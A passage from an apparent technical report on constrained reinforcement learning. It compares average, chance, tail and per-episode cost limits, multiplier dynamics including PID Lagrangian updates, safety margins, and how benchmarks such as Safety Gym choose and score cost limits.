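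Chance and tail limits give the same policy here only because of the numbers chosen. If a trip on the short route cost 70 instead of 7, the chance limit would still allow 10% of trips to take it, and the average cost would be 9.7. The tail limit would reduce short trips to about 0.6%, and the average limit to about 3%. A chance limit restricts how often violations happen but not how large they are, so it can be looser than an average limit when violations are severe.

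The four forms also respond differently as the number changes. With the original costs, the best rewards are:

| Limit d | Average cost | At most 10% of trips over d | Average of worst 20% | Every trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 10.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10 |
| 6 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 10 |
| 7 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Only the average limit produces a concave curve without jumps. The chance limit has an awkward effect at d = 2, where the middle route (cost 3) and the short route (cost 7) both exceed the limit. A trip on either route uses the same amount of the 10% allowance, so the best policy uses the whole allowance on the short route and never takes the middle one.

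Under the tail limit, the best reward approaches 5.2 just below d = 3 and then jumps to 10. The earlier argument for concavity assumed that a mixture's cost is the average of its parts' costs, which is not true of the cost of the worst 20% of trips. The long route alone has a tail cost of 1 and the middle route alone has 3, but an even mixture also has 3, because middle trips fill the entire worst 20%. The previous section's rules for reading a multiplier as the slope of a concave frontier therefore do not apply to these other kinds of limit.

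### Why a limit on every episode needs a running total

Each trip in these examples has a fixed cost. If costs are random and build up over an episode, a limit that applies to each episode also changes what the agent needs to remember.

Suppose a shift has two trips and must never cost more than 10 in total. The short route costs 7 when the lobby is crowded and 3 when it is empty. Each happens half the time, and the robot learns which only on the way. Under the best plan, the robot takes the short route first. If that trip costs 3, the robot has 7 left and can take the short route again. If it costs 7, the robot has 3 left and must take the middle route. The robot earns 23 on average with this plan. A robot that does not track the cost so far must choose both routes in advance, and its best safe choice is one short trip and one middle trip, which earns 22.

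If the limit of 10 applied only to the average cost per shift, the robot could take the short route twice without remembering anything. It would earn 24 at an average cost of exactly 10, but a quarter of its shifts would cost 14. Memory does not help with an average limit because the cost already incurred does not affect which later choices are worth their expected cost.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, also point out that the policy must map both the state and the remaining budget to an action when a robot has a fixed supply of energy or a game ends when the player's health runs out. This multiplies the number of states. With 100 ordinary states and a budget of 25 whole units, there are about 2,500 combinations, and with three such budgets there are about 1.6 million. They reduce the experience needed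 by using the fact that the new budget is always the old one minus the amount used, so the agent does not have to learn how the budget changes. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of budgets.

A related form, the anytime limit, requires that the running total of costs never exceed the budget. If costs are never negative, this is equivalent to limiting the episode's total, because the running total cannot fall. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent that knows its cumulative cost can behave optimally without randomising. They also show that finding even a good approximation is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), though efficient methods exist if the agent may exceed the budget slightly and the costs are not too large. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in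 Polynomial Time*, treats average, every-episode and anytime limits in one framework for policies that do not randomise.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned the idea into a simple addition to existing training methods. The agent sees its remaining budget z alongside its usual observations. The budget starts at d and falls by the cost of each step:

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ

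Once the remaining budget z is negative, a large penalty replaces the ordinary reward. This gives the agent an ordinary problem with no separate limit or multiplier. Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal policy depends only on the state and the remaining budget. They also prove that if the penalty is infinite and some optimal policy avoids it, that policy is optimal under the every-episode limit.

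In practice, training needs a finite penalty, so the guarantee is only approximate. In a double-pendulum balancing task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high cost, but some of these episodes reappeared at penalties of 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since these penalties were far larger than the ordinary loss per step, which was between 0 and 1.

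In another experiment, the agent could not see its remaining budget. In the double-pendulum task, it left much of the budget unused and performed considerably worse, like the robot that has to plan both trips in advance. In a simpler pendulum task, hiding the budget made little difference because every episode began in nearly the same position, so the agent had always used about the same amount by any given step.

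### Measured costs under different kinds of limit

Sootla and colleagues compared several methods on a version of Safety Gym's Car Goal task, in which a simulated car drives to a target near a fixed danger zone. Each step in the zone costs 1. They set limits equal to the average cost of an agent trained without one, which for this task is about 20. The results come from episodes during training:

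| Kind of limit and method | Return | Mean cost | 90% of episodes at or below | 99% of episodes at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Average, Lagrangian method | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Average, Lagrangian method with a steadier multiplier | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Average, constrained policy optimisation | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Average of worst 1% | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
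| Every episode, Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

All three methods that limited average cost met the limit, yet at least a tenth of their episodes had a cost of around 50. The method that limited cost in every episode almost eliminated it, with a return only about 3% lower than theirs. However, the choice of limit exaggerates the contrast. An agent with no limit already had an average cost of about 20, so the average limit required almost no change in the agent's behaviour, while the same number was a severe restriction when applied to every episode.

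The Sauté agent did not fully achieve its aim either. Its mean cost was 0.22, but at least 99% of episodes had zero cost, so the rest must have had a mean cost of at least 22, which is above the limit.

A more informative comparison comes from Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. They trained agents on CarGoal1, a related task from the newer Safety Gymnasium suite, with a limit of 25. Some agents had a limit on average cost. Others had a limit on excess cost, which is the amount by which an episode goes over 25, averaged over all episodes. Requiring zero excess is the same as limiting every episode, but Moghimi and Ávila Pires allowed a small tolerance. All the agents in this table could see their running total:

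| Budgets used in training | Limit applies to | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 only | Average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| 25 only | Excess cost | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Random, 0 to 30 | Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Random, 0 to 30 | Excess cost | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

Switching from an average limit to an excess limit reduced return by 18% in one pair and by 2% in the other. The smaller loss came with more violations, so neither figure measures the return lost under a strict every-episode limit. The agent with a 0.7% violation rate had a mean cost of only 2.9, and a better policy might have used more of the budget to get a higher return. The excess limit still made episodes with a cost above 25 much rarer in both pairs. As the theory predicts, an average-limit agent that could not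 see its running total had a return of 36.7, almost the same as the one that could.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, had much less success with PointGoal1, a similar task with a simpler robot. They tested five standard methods with a limit of 25 on average cost. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes ranged from 110 to 229. Four of the methods also broke the average limit, so the choice of an average limit cannot explain all of those bad episodes. The fifth, constrained policy optimisation, met the limit with a mean cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139 and it earned very little reward.

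Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter methods on PointGoal1, including a budget state modelled on Sauté. As the penalties on cost grew stronger, return fell towards zero while the worst-10% cost stayed above about 130. Some layouts may have been unsolvable, because Tetteh and Fleming drew a new one for every episode, whereas Sootla and colleagues had used a fixed danger zone to avoid this problem. But Moghimi and Ávila Pires had good results on CarGoal1, which suggests that the failure on PointGoal1 was due more to the difficulty of training than to an impossible requirement. In simulated running tasks, where cost counts the steps above a set speed, Tetteh and Fleming found several methods that kept the worst-10% cost within the limit and still earned high reward.

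### Where the agent starts

An average limit also lets an agent offset high costs from some starting points against low costs from others. In the double-pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues observed that agents with an average limit put performance first from some starting positions and safety first from others. This satisfied the limit overall but made costs vary widely.

The best policy therefore depends on how often the agent starts in each place. Suppose half the delivery robot's trips start at the usual depot and half at a second depot, which has a single route with a cost of 1. Under an average limit of 4, the robot can take the short route on every trip from the usual depot, because 7 and 1 average to 4. If the second depot closes, the same policy has an average cost of 7. The best policy is then to take the short route on only a quarter of trips, even though the limit and the routes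 have not changed.

In a problem without limits, one policy can be optimal from every starting state. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study how far this fails when there are limits. They simulated a pendulum that a motor must hold upright above water, with one limit on time under water and another on energy. They found the best policy for each of three starting distributions, then tested each policy on 100 random starting distributions. A policy passed if it met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best achievable reward.

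| Starting distribution used to find the policy | Share of random distributions on which it passed |
|---|---|
| Mostly upright | 33% |
| Mostly hanging down | 1% |
| Uniform | 51% |

The policy for upright starts usually failed by using too much energy. A pendulum that starts upright rarely falls, so the policy could waste energy in other positions with almost no effect on its average. The other two policies met the limits from a wider range of starts but were sometimes too cautious to earn the best reward.

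Checking whether an existing policy still meets its limit is easy, because its expected cost is the average of its costs from each starting state. Finding the best reward under a new starting distribution normally means solving the problem again. Tercan and Ozay avoid this with an upper bound from a single solution of the linear programme. In this report's notation, with β(s) for the new probability of starting in state s and d′ for a new limit, the best reward is at most

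Σ β(s) W(s) + λd′

Here W(s) is a value that the original solution assigns to starting in s, and λ is that solution's multiplier. If the starting distribution stays the same, this bound is the straight-line bound on V(d′) from the previous section. In 100 randomly generated problems with unchanged limits, the median gap between the bound and the true best reward was below 0.3%, even for the starting distributions furthest from the original.

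When the limit applies to every episode, the best policy no longer has to depend on the starting distribution. Including the remaining budget in the state makes this an ordinary decision problem, so one policy can be optimal from every start where the limit can be met. The agent then cannot use savings at the second depot to offset short trips from the first.

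## Why training is less reliable under strict limits

So far, the best policy for each limit has been calculated exactly. A learning agent has to estimate its costs from a limited number of trials, and an error in the estimate can put it over the limit. Suppose the three-route robot has a limit of 5, and it estimates from its trials that the short route costs 6.6 on average, when the true average is 7. It then calculates that it can take the short route on 56% of trips, which gives a true average cost of 5.2.

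A designer can allow for such errors by having the agent aim below the limit. When slack is small, the agent can't aim much lower, and each unit of safety margin may greatly reduce its reward.

### How much data a limit requires

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many samples a learner needs. They consider a discounted problem with S states and A actions, and a simulator that shows the learner the result of any action in any state. The learner has to find, with high probability, a policy whose reward is within ε of the best. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples is:

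SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) if the policy may exceed the limit by up to ε

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²) if the policy may not exceed the limit at all

Here ζ is the slack and γ is the discount factor, which is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The first formula is the same as for a problem with no limit, so it does not depend on the slack. The second grows with the inverse square of the slack. If γ is 0.99 and each step costs at most 1, the total cost cannot exceed 100, and the second formula gives (100/ζ)² times as many samples as the first. That is 4 times as many with a slack of 50, 100 times with a slack of 10, and 10,000 times with a slack of 1.

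The difference comes from the margin the learner needs. When no violation is allowed, Vaswani and colleagues train to a limit that is stricter by ε(1 − γ)ζ/20. The earlier ceiling on the shadow price is 1/((1 − γ)ζ) here, so the margin reduces reward by at most roughly ε/20. The margin helps only if the error in the estimated cost is smaller than the margin. The learner therefore has to estimate cost to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ instead of ε, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of this tolerance. Replacing ε with ε(1 − γ)ζ in the first formula gives the second. When small violations are allowed, the learner can instead train to a limit that is looser by 3ε/8.

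Wei and colleagues give the corresponding formulas for long-run averages as SA(B + H)/ε² and SA(B + H)/(ε²ζ²), under a technical condition on the variance. B bounds the time an agent takes to reach the states it will keep visiting, and H bounds how much its starting point affects its later totals. The second formula depends on the inverse square of the slack, ζ, even without discounting.

Both papers also construct worst-case problems in which a learner cannot avoid this dependence on slack. In the building task described earlier, however, the shadow price levelled off as slack shrank, and a learner could use a wider margin than the one assumed in the theory.

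Both methods return a random mixture of all the policies produced during training. In practice, engineers usually keep only the last policy, but it may be well above or below the limit even if the mixture is close to it.

### How the multiplier overshoots

The usual Lagrangian method measures the current policy's cost C, then updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, old λ + K(C − d))

The step size K sets how quickly the multiplier reacts. Suppose the limit is 25 and K is 0.1. In this invented example, each policy update raises cost by 10 if λ is 0, leaves it unchanged if λ is 1, and lowers it by 10 if λ is 2. The first cost and multiplier columns below show what happens when training starts at a cost of 25 with λ at 0:

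| Iteration | Cost, usual update | λ after update | Cost, with proportional term | λ after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 1 | 35 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 35 | 2 | 30 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 25 | 2 | 22.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 21.3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 15 | 0 | 24.4 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 25 | 0 | 26.6 | 1.05 |

At iteration 2, the cost is 10 over the limit, so the multiplier λ rises by 0.1 × 10 = 1. This stops the cost from rising but does not reduce it. At iteration 3, λ rises to 2 and the cost starts to fall. By iteration 4 the cost is back at 25, but λ is still 2, so the next policy update takes the cost down to 15. The multiplier then falls to 0 and the cycle starts again. The average cost over the cycle equals the limit of 25, but the policy at iteration 3 has a cost of 35.

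Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this rule as integral control, which responds to accumulated error. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the limit. In a smooth oscillation, the multiplier therefore lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues saw this lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons.

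A larger K makes the swings smaller and faster. However, measured costs are noisy, and a large K also magnifies the noise. In the button task, a step size of 0.1 threw the multiplier back and forth between extremes and lowered the return, while a step size of 0.001 left large oscillations. (Existing convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which can mean many updates above the limit before the penalty takes full effect.)

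Stooke and colleagues therefore added two terms to the rule, making it a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

Δ is the current excess, C − d. I is the running total of past and present excesses, with a floor of zero. D is the rise in cost since the previous measurement, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives essentially the usual update.

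The proportional term, K_P Δ, responds to the current excess and disappears once the cost is back at the limit. The last two columns of the table use K_P = 0.05 and K_I = 0.1. λ is already 1.5 at iteration 2, so the cost starts to fall one iteration earlier. The swings then halve about every two iterations. In the button task, Stooke and colleagues found that a proportional term damped the oscillations at all four limits they tried, from 50 to 200. Across four Safety Gym tasks, it also reduced the total violation during training at every step size below 0.1.

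The derivative term, K_D D, acts while the cost is still below the limit. If the invented agent starts at a cost of 0, the usual update leaves λ at 0 until the cost passes 25, and the cost peaks at 35. With K_D = 0.05 and no proportional term, the penalty starts as soon as the cost begins to rise, and the cost peaks at about 32.

Raising a limit partway through training can cause the same kind of overshoot. Suppose the invented agent's cost has settled at a limit of 10, with the multiplier λ at 1, and the designer raises the limit to 35. The cost is now 25 below the limit, so the usual update cuts λ to 0. The cost then climbs to 45 before λ rises enough to stop it. Adding a derivative term with K_D = 0.05 lowers that peak to about 42.

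After 5 million steps of training, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 35 for a simple robot driving to a goal, and from 50 to 100 for a car pressing buttons. In both tasks, the derivative term made the cost rise more gradually and reduced the overshoot. These runs only cover relaxing the limit. Tightening it is harder because the agent starts out violating the new limit.

More recently, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, kept the usual update for λ but added a temporary penalty whenever the agent is over its limit. The policy then trains with an effective multiplier of

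λ + α w max(0, C − d)

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. The weight w is roughly 1 divided by the squared steepness of the cost, where steepness is how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy's parameters. The correction is therefore gentler where the cost responds more sharply, to avoid overshooting. The extra term vanishes once the agent meets the limit, so it does not change which policies solve the problem. On navigation and locomotion benchmarks, Belouadah and colleagues report faster recovery from violations and higher return within the limit than with existing multiplier and penalty methods. But their analysis assumes some slack, so it does not cover a limit equal to the lowest achievable cost.

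### Limits of zero

A strict limit makes the multiplier λ fall much more slowly than it rises. A policy's cost can exceed the limit by any amount, but it can never be below the limit by more than the limit itself. Suppose K is 0.1 and one bad batch of episodes has an average cost of 50. With a limit of 25, λ rises by 2.5, and one batch with no cost brings it back down. With a limit of 1, λ rises by 4.9 and takes 49 cost-free batches to come back down, since each lowers it by only 0.1, and with a limit of 0 it never falls.

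In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out that results at a limit of zero depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value. The agent may behave unsafely if this value is low, or stay too cautious permanently if it is high.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which does not rely on a gradually adjusted multiplier, has a different problem. At each update, it selects the best policy that is close to the current one and meets the limit. If there is none, it reduces cost as fast as it can, regardless of reward. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses whether to enter a second state, where one action is safe and rewarding and another incurs a cost. The ideal agent always enters and takes the safe action. Under CPO, the probability of entering can never rise above its starting value, because entering more often would increase the risk of taking the costly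 action. If the agent initially enters 30% of the time, it can never earn more than 30% of the best reward.

Wagner and colleagues' own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available among nearby policies, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. They set the share to 75%. They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven tasks, all with a cost limit of zero. The table shows five of the eleven methods on two tasks. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that keep each policy update small. Hopper is a one-legged robot that incurs a cost when it exceeds a set speed.

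| Method | Point Goal return | Point Goal mean cost | Point Goal episodes with no cost | Hopper return | Hopper episodes with no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 860 | 100% |
| PPO with usual multiplier | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 890 | 58% |
| TRPO with usual multiplier | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 160 | 60% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | −2.3 | 17 | 81% | 1,000 | 84% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | 880 | 100% |

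None of the methods came near zero cost on Point Goal, where hazards often lie between the robot and its target. CPO was the safest of the five, but both it and the PID method had negative returns. On Hopper, CPO met the limit in every episode, with about the same return as SB-TRPO. A limit of zero leaves no slack in either task, so slack alone cannot explain the difference. Avoiding Point Goal's randomly placed hazards takes much more skill than obeying Hopper's speed limit, which a robot can do by slowing down.

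SB-TRPO gives a better balance on Point Goal, but almost a third of its episodes still incurred a cost. It also requires designers to choose a share instead of a limit. When Wagner and colleagues raised the share from 60% to 90%, safety increased and reward fell.

Designers sometimes respond to these difficulties by raising the limit slightly. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated hand to turn a pen, with a cost of 1 for dropping it. At a limit of 0, the agents learned nothing about the task. At a limit of 0.01, agents trained with CPO learned to keep the hand still. The researchers therefore used a limit of 0.1 for this task and for three running tasks in which a fall has a cost of 1.

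An episode of the pen task can contain only one drop, so raising the limit from 0 to 0.1 allowed agents to drop the pen in about one episode in ten. The new limit reflects what the agents could learn, not how many drops are acceptable.

Mani and colleagues attribute the extreme caution to early failures, which discourage an agent from exploring before it has learned which situations are dangerous. They gave agents an extra input that predicts how many steps away the next unsafe state is. At the limit of 0.1, this raised CPO's return on the pen task from about 4,150 to 7,180 and reduced drops during training from about 6,670 to 4,800. At least part of the caution therefore came from poor information and could be reduced without loosening the limit.

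Raising the limit does not always help much either. Wagner and colleagues also trained the ten other methods with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the agents became less safe and earned little extra reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but became clearly less safe.

### Changing the limit during training

A designer can also start with a loose limit and tighten it as the agent improves. A schedule fixed in advance is called a curriculum. Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, let the training process adjust the limit instead, by alternating between two stages:

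1. Maximise reward under the current limit.
2. Minimise cost without giving up the reward just achieved, and use the resulting cost as the new limit.

Once the limit settles, the method compares it with the designer's intended limit. If the current limit is too high, the method moves the policy to a somewhat stricter one and repeats the two stages. If it is much too low, the method loosens it.

Ma and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, with a limit of 2 on each of several costs. They used the same underlying optimiser with three kinds of limit:

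| Limit during training | Final reward, normalised |
|---|---|
| Adjusted by the two stages | 0.93 ± 0.02 |
| Tightened on a fixed schedule | 0.86 ± 0.03 |
| Fixed at 2 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

All three met the final limits. The fixed schedule produced high reward early in training, but most of the advantage disappeared as the limit tightened, and the final gain of 0.01 is well within the variation between runs. The gain from the two-stage method is more convincing, but in a simpler task with a limit of 25, the method ended with a lower return than a fixed limit did (27.1 compared with 31.5), along with a lower cost (1.1 compared with 6.2). Both methods of tightening also let the agent exceed its final limit for part of training, so they suit simulators better than physical robots.

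### Aiming below the limit

Even a method that meets its limit on average will violate it in about half of its training runs. A designer who wants most runs to comply can train to a stricter limit than the real one, which is similar to the approach used in the sample-complexity proofs.

Suppose the real limit is 25 and the final cost varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2. If the variation follows a normal distribution, 95% of runs finish below the target plus 1.645 standard deviations. The target should therefore be

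25 − 1.645 × 2 ≈ 21.7

The margin reduces reward by roughly 3.3 times the shadow price. If the shadow price is 0.2, for example, the loss is about 0.66. As with any tightening of the limit, the true loss may be somewhat larger.

At a limit of 25, Ma and colleagues report standard deviations of about 2 in the final costs of several methods, but the average costs were often off target as well. On one car task, the fixed-limit version of their optimiser finished at 27.5 ± 2.1. A designer using it would have to subtract 2.5 for the overshoot, in addition to the margin for variation, and aim for about 19. On another car task, a standard Lagrangian method finished at 152 ± 73. Allowing for that much variation would take a margin of about 120, nearly five times the limit, so the designer would have to make training more stable before a margin could help.

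Each of these spreads comes from only five runs, too few to set a margin precisely. If five runs have a standard deviation of 2, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7, so the right target could be from about 23 down to 16.

If designers can test finished policies safely, they may lose less reward by aiming for a cost of 25, training several agents and discarding those that exceed it. About half would pass if the method meets its target on average, so this approach takes more computing time. The tests need enough episodes to distinguish a cost of 24 from a cost of 26.

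A margin also can't be larger than the slack. If the limit is 5 and the lowest achievable cost is 2, the slack is 3, so no policy can meet a target 3.3 below the limit. The designer then has to reduce the variation between runs, rely on testing, or accept that more than 5% of runs will exceed the limit.

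## How benchmarks set their cost limits

Many of the experiments described so far used a cost limit of 25 per episode, while others used 20, 0.1 or zero. The choice affects which training methods look good, because a benchmark (a shared set of tasks for comparing methods) scores each method on its return and on whether it met the limit.

### Where the limit of 25 comes from

Safety Gym came without a cost limit, so Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their own experiments. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and a step had a cost of 1 if the agent did anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. The limit allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5% of steps. Staying in a danger zone for 25 steps counted the same as 25 separate one-step visits. The paper lists the limit among the training settings without giving a reason for it.

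Later software kept the limit of 25. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor to Safety Gym, along with SafePO, a library of training methods, and compared the methods at that limit. The example code on the *Lagrangian Methods* page of SafePO's documentation also uses 25. The page discusses how several other settings affect performance but does not explain why the limit is 25.

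At least one paper credits its cost limit to the wrong source. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) trained simulated robots to walk without exceeding a set speed. Their appendix gives the cost limit as 25 and attributes this recommendation to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020). But Zhang and colleagues measured cost differently in their own speed tasks and gave each robot a separate limit, from about 20 to 152. The main text of the 2026 paper also gives a different limit, 5, for the same walking tasks.

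Researchers seem to have inherited the limit of 25 as a convention, and nothing in its history suggests that anyone judged danger in 2.5% of steps to be acceptable.

### What 25 requires in different tasks

Ji and colleagues report costs as multiples of the limit. Their results for PPO, trained with no limit at all, show how much the severity of the same number varies:

| Task | Unsafe steps per episode without a limit | 25 as a share of that |
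|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot pushes a box | 33 | 76% |
| Simple robot drives to a goal | 48 | 52% |
| Car drives to a goal | 60 | 42% |
| Car presses buttons | 402 | 6% |
| Humanoid runs | 961 | 3% |

An agent has to remove only a quarter of its unsafe steps in the first task, but almost all of them in the last.

Ray and colleagues' results show a similar problem within one suite. TRPO with the usual multiplier earned 51% of an unconstrained PPO agent's return on the nine easier environments and 15% on the nine with more hazards. Some of that drop may be because crowded scenes are harder to learn in, but the limit also became much stricter relative to the number of hazards.

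### Other rules for choosing a limit

Zhang and colleagues set each limit as a share of the cost that an unconstrained agent incurs. They trained a PPO agent for a million samples with no limit, measured its cost, and used half of that as the limit. In a supplementary experiment they used 25%, 50% and 75%. This ensures that the limit demands a real change in behaviour in every task. However, it also makes the limit depend on how good the reference agent is. If the agent trains for longer and learns to run faster, the limit rises, although nothing about the danger has changed. Equal shares are not equally hard to meet either, since one task may have a safe alternative that another lacks. (A limit based on a measured return–cost frontier would take this into account.)

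Designers can also choose a limit for each task by hand. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, used 5 for three running tasks and 20, 35 and 40 for three navigation tasks called Goal, Push and Button. They set higher limits for harder tasks, arguing that a single limit would be too loose to matter in easy tasks and impossible to meet in hard ones. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it is backwards as a safety requirement because it allows the robot in Button, which shares the floor with moving obstacles, twice as many collisions as the robot in Goal.

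Offline benchmarks, in which agents learn from recorded data instead of by trial and error, often test each method at several limits and average the results. This makes the outcome depend less on any one limit, but the average can hide a failure at the strictest one.

Wagner and colleagues used a limit of zero. With this limit, researchers do not have to decide how many unsafe steps to allow, so the safety requirement depends entirely on how they define a hazard.

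Designers may set a limit just above zero without expecting the agent to reach it. In a driving simulator, Li, Kooij and Spaan assigned a cost of 10 to a crash and set the limit at 0.01, which allows one crash in 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with their method crashed or left the road in 103 of 2,000 test episodes of an overtaking task, for an average cost of at least 0.5, about 50 times the limit. They had chosen the limit so that the agent's cost would stay above it throughout training and the agent would keep trying to reduce that cost, which in effect made the limit an instruction to minimise cost.

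### A test of one limit for every task

Li, Ruan and Geng also repeated their experiments with the same limit of 20 on all six tasks. One method, PPO with the usual multiplier, had access to the true cost. The other three were the researchers' own method, PbCRL, and two earlier ones, RLSF and PPO-BT. These three inferred what was unsafe from comparisons between pairs of episodes, and the researchers generated those comparisons from the true cost.

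| Method | Push return, limit 35 | Push return, limit 20 | Push cost, limit 20 | Button return, limit 40 | Button return, limit 20 | Button cost, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with true cost | 4.77 | 1.81 | 19.8 | 8.96 | 2.62 | 18.5 |
| PbCRL | 3.20 | 1.77 | 20.7 | 8.73 | 1.78 | 19.1 |
| RLSF | 1.07 | 0.73 | 14.4 | −2.01 | −2.73 | 3.4 |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 | 1.90 | 28.2 | 9.01 | 1.97 | 25.7 |

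Returns on Push and Button fell close to zero for every method except RLSF on Button, whose return was already negative. Li, Ruan and Geng conclude that the uniform limit made the methods indistinguishable. This is mostly right for return. On Push, the returns of three of the four methods were within 0.13 of each other, whereas at a limit of 35 the same three spanned 1.57.

The methods still differed in cost. PPO-BT exceeded the limit by 41% on Push and 29% on Button, while RLSF stayed well below it on both, so the test could help researchers compare how correctly the methods infer the safety requirement. The low returns are also useful to a designer who needs a limit of 20, since they suggest that none of these methods can yet do much on Push or Button with only 20 unsafe steps per episode.

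### Speed thresholds

Raising the cost limit from 5 to 20 had little effect in the three running tasks. The return of PPO with the true cost rose by 7% for a two-legged "cheetah", 1% for a walker and 6% for a humanoid. This is probably because of how the tasks define a hazard. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot is above a speed threshold and 0 otherwise, so the threshold caps the robot's speed for nearly the whole episode. The higher limit only lets the robot exceed that speed for another 15 steps out of 1,000.

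Li, Kooij and Spaan took their speed thresholds from Safety-Gymnasium, which sets them at 0.7402 for the hopper, 2.3415 for the walker, 2.6222 for a four-legged "ant" and 1.4119 for the humanoid. Figures this precise look like measurements of trained robots rather than judgements about which speeds are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues set their limits at half the speed of an unconstrained agent, and a similar rule would produce numbers like these.

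The tasks used by Zhang and colleagues have no speed threshold. The cost of each step is the robot's speed, so slowing down always reduces cost, and a robot can make up for a fast stretch with a slow one. Safety-Gymnasium does use a threshold, so an ant moving at 2.6 incurs no cost, while one moving at 2.7 incurs as much as one moving at 5. Both kinds of task limit speed, but d means something different in each. To make the Safety-Gymnasium robots run more slowly, a designer would have to lower the threshold, because even with d set to zero they could run just below it indefinitely.

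### How scoring rules treat the limit

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, however small the breach. Of two agents that meet the limit, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower average cost over training and is no worse on the other measure. They present this as one common rule and accept that other rules may suit other situations.

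Under this rule, a small difference in cost can outweigh a large difference in return. In the car task from Ji and colleagues, TRPO with a multiplier earned 82% of the unconstrained return with a cost of about 27. Another multiplier method, RCPO, earned 55% with a cost of about 21.5. RCPO ranks higher at a limit of 25 because only it complies, but at a limit of 28 both agents would comply, and RCPO's lower return would keep it from ranking higher.

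The difference between a method's cost and the limit can even be smaller than the measurement error. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 151.99 for the cheetah. Their own method earned a reward of 1,612 with a cost of 152.4 ± 1.6, while PPO with a multiplier earned 1,141 with a cost of 151.5 ± 1.9. If the limit is applied strictly, PPO ranks first because their method exceeds the limit by 0.4, well within the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat their method as approximately compliant.

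To combine results from many environments, Ray and colleagues divide an agent's excess cost by the excess of an unconstrained agent:

violation = max(0, C − d) / (C₀ − d)

Here C is the agent's cost and C₀ is the unconstrained agent's. An agent with a cost of 40 and a limit of 25 has a violation of 15/25, or 0.6, if C₀ is 50, and 15/175, or about 0.09, if C₀ is 200. The same 15 extra unsafe steps therefore count about seven times as much in the less dangerous environment. The score also breaks down if the limit is at or above C₀, because the formula then uses a millionth as the denominator. An agent whose cost is 1 over the limit would get a violation of a million.

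Ji and colleagues divide cost by the limit and count any result above 1 as a breach. Offline benchmarks use the same test. The ratio is easy to read, but it is undefined when the limit is zero, and averaging it across limits can mislead. Suppose a method has costs of 30, 32 and 56 at limits of 20, 40 and 80. Its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.7, which average exactly 1, so the method passes even though it exceeded the strictest limit by 50%.

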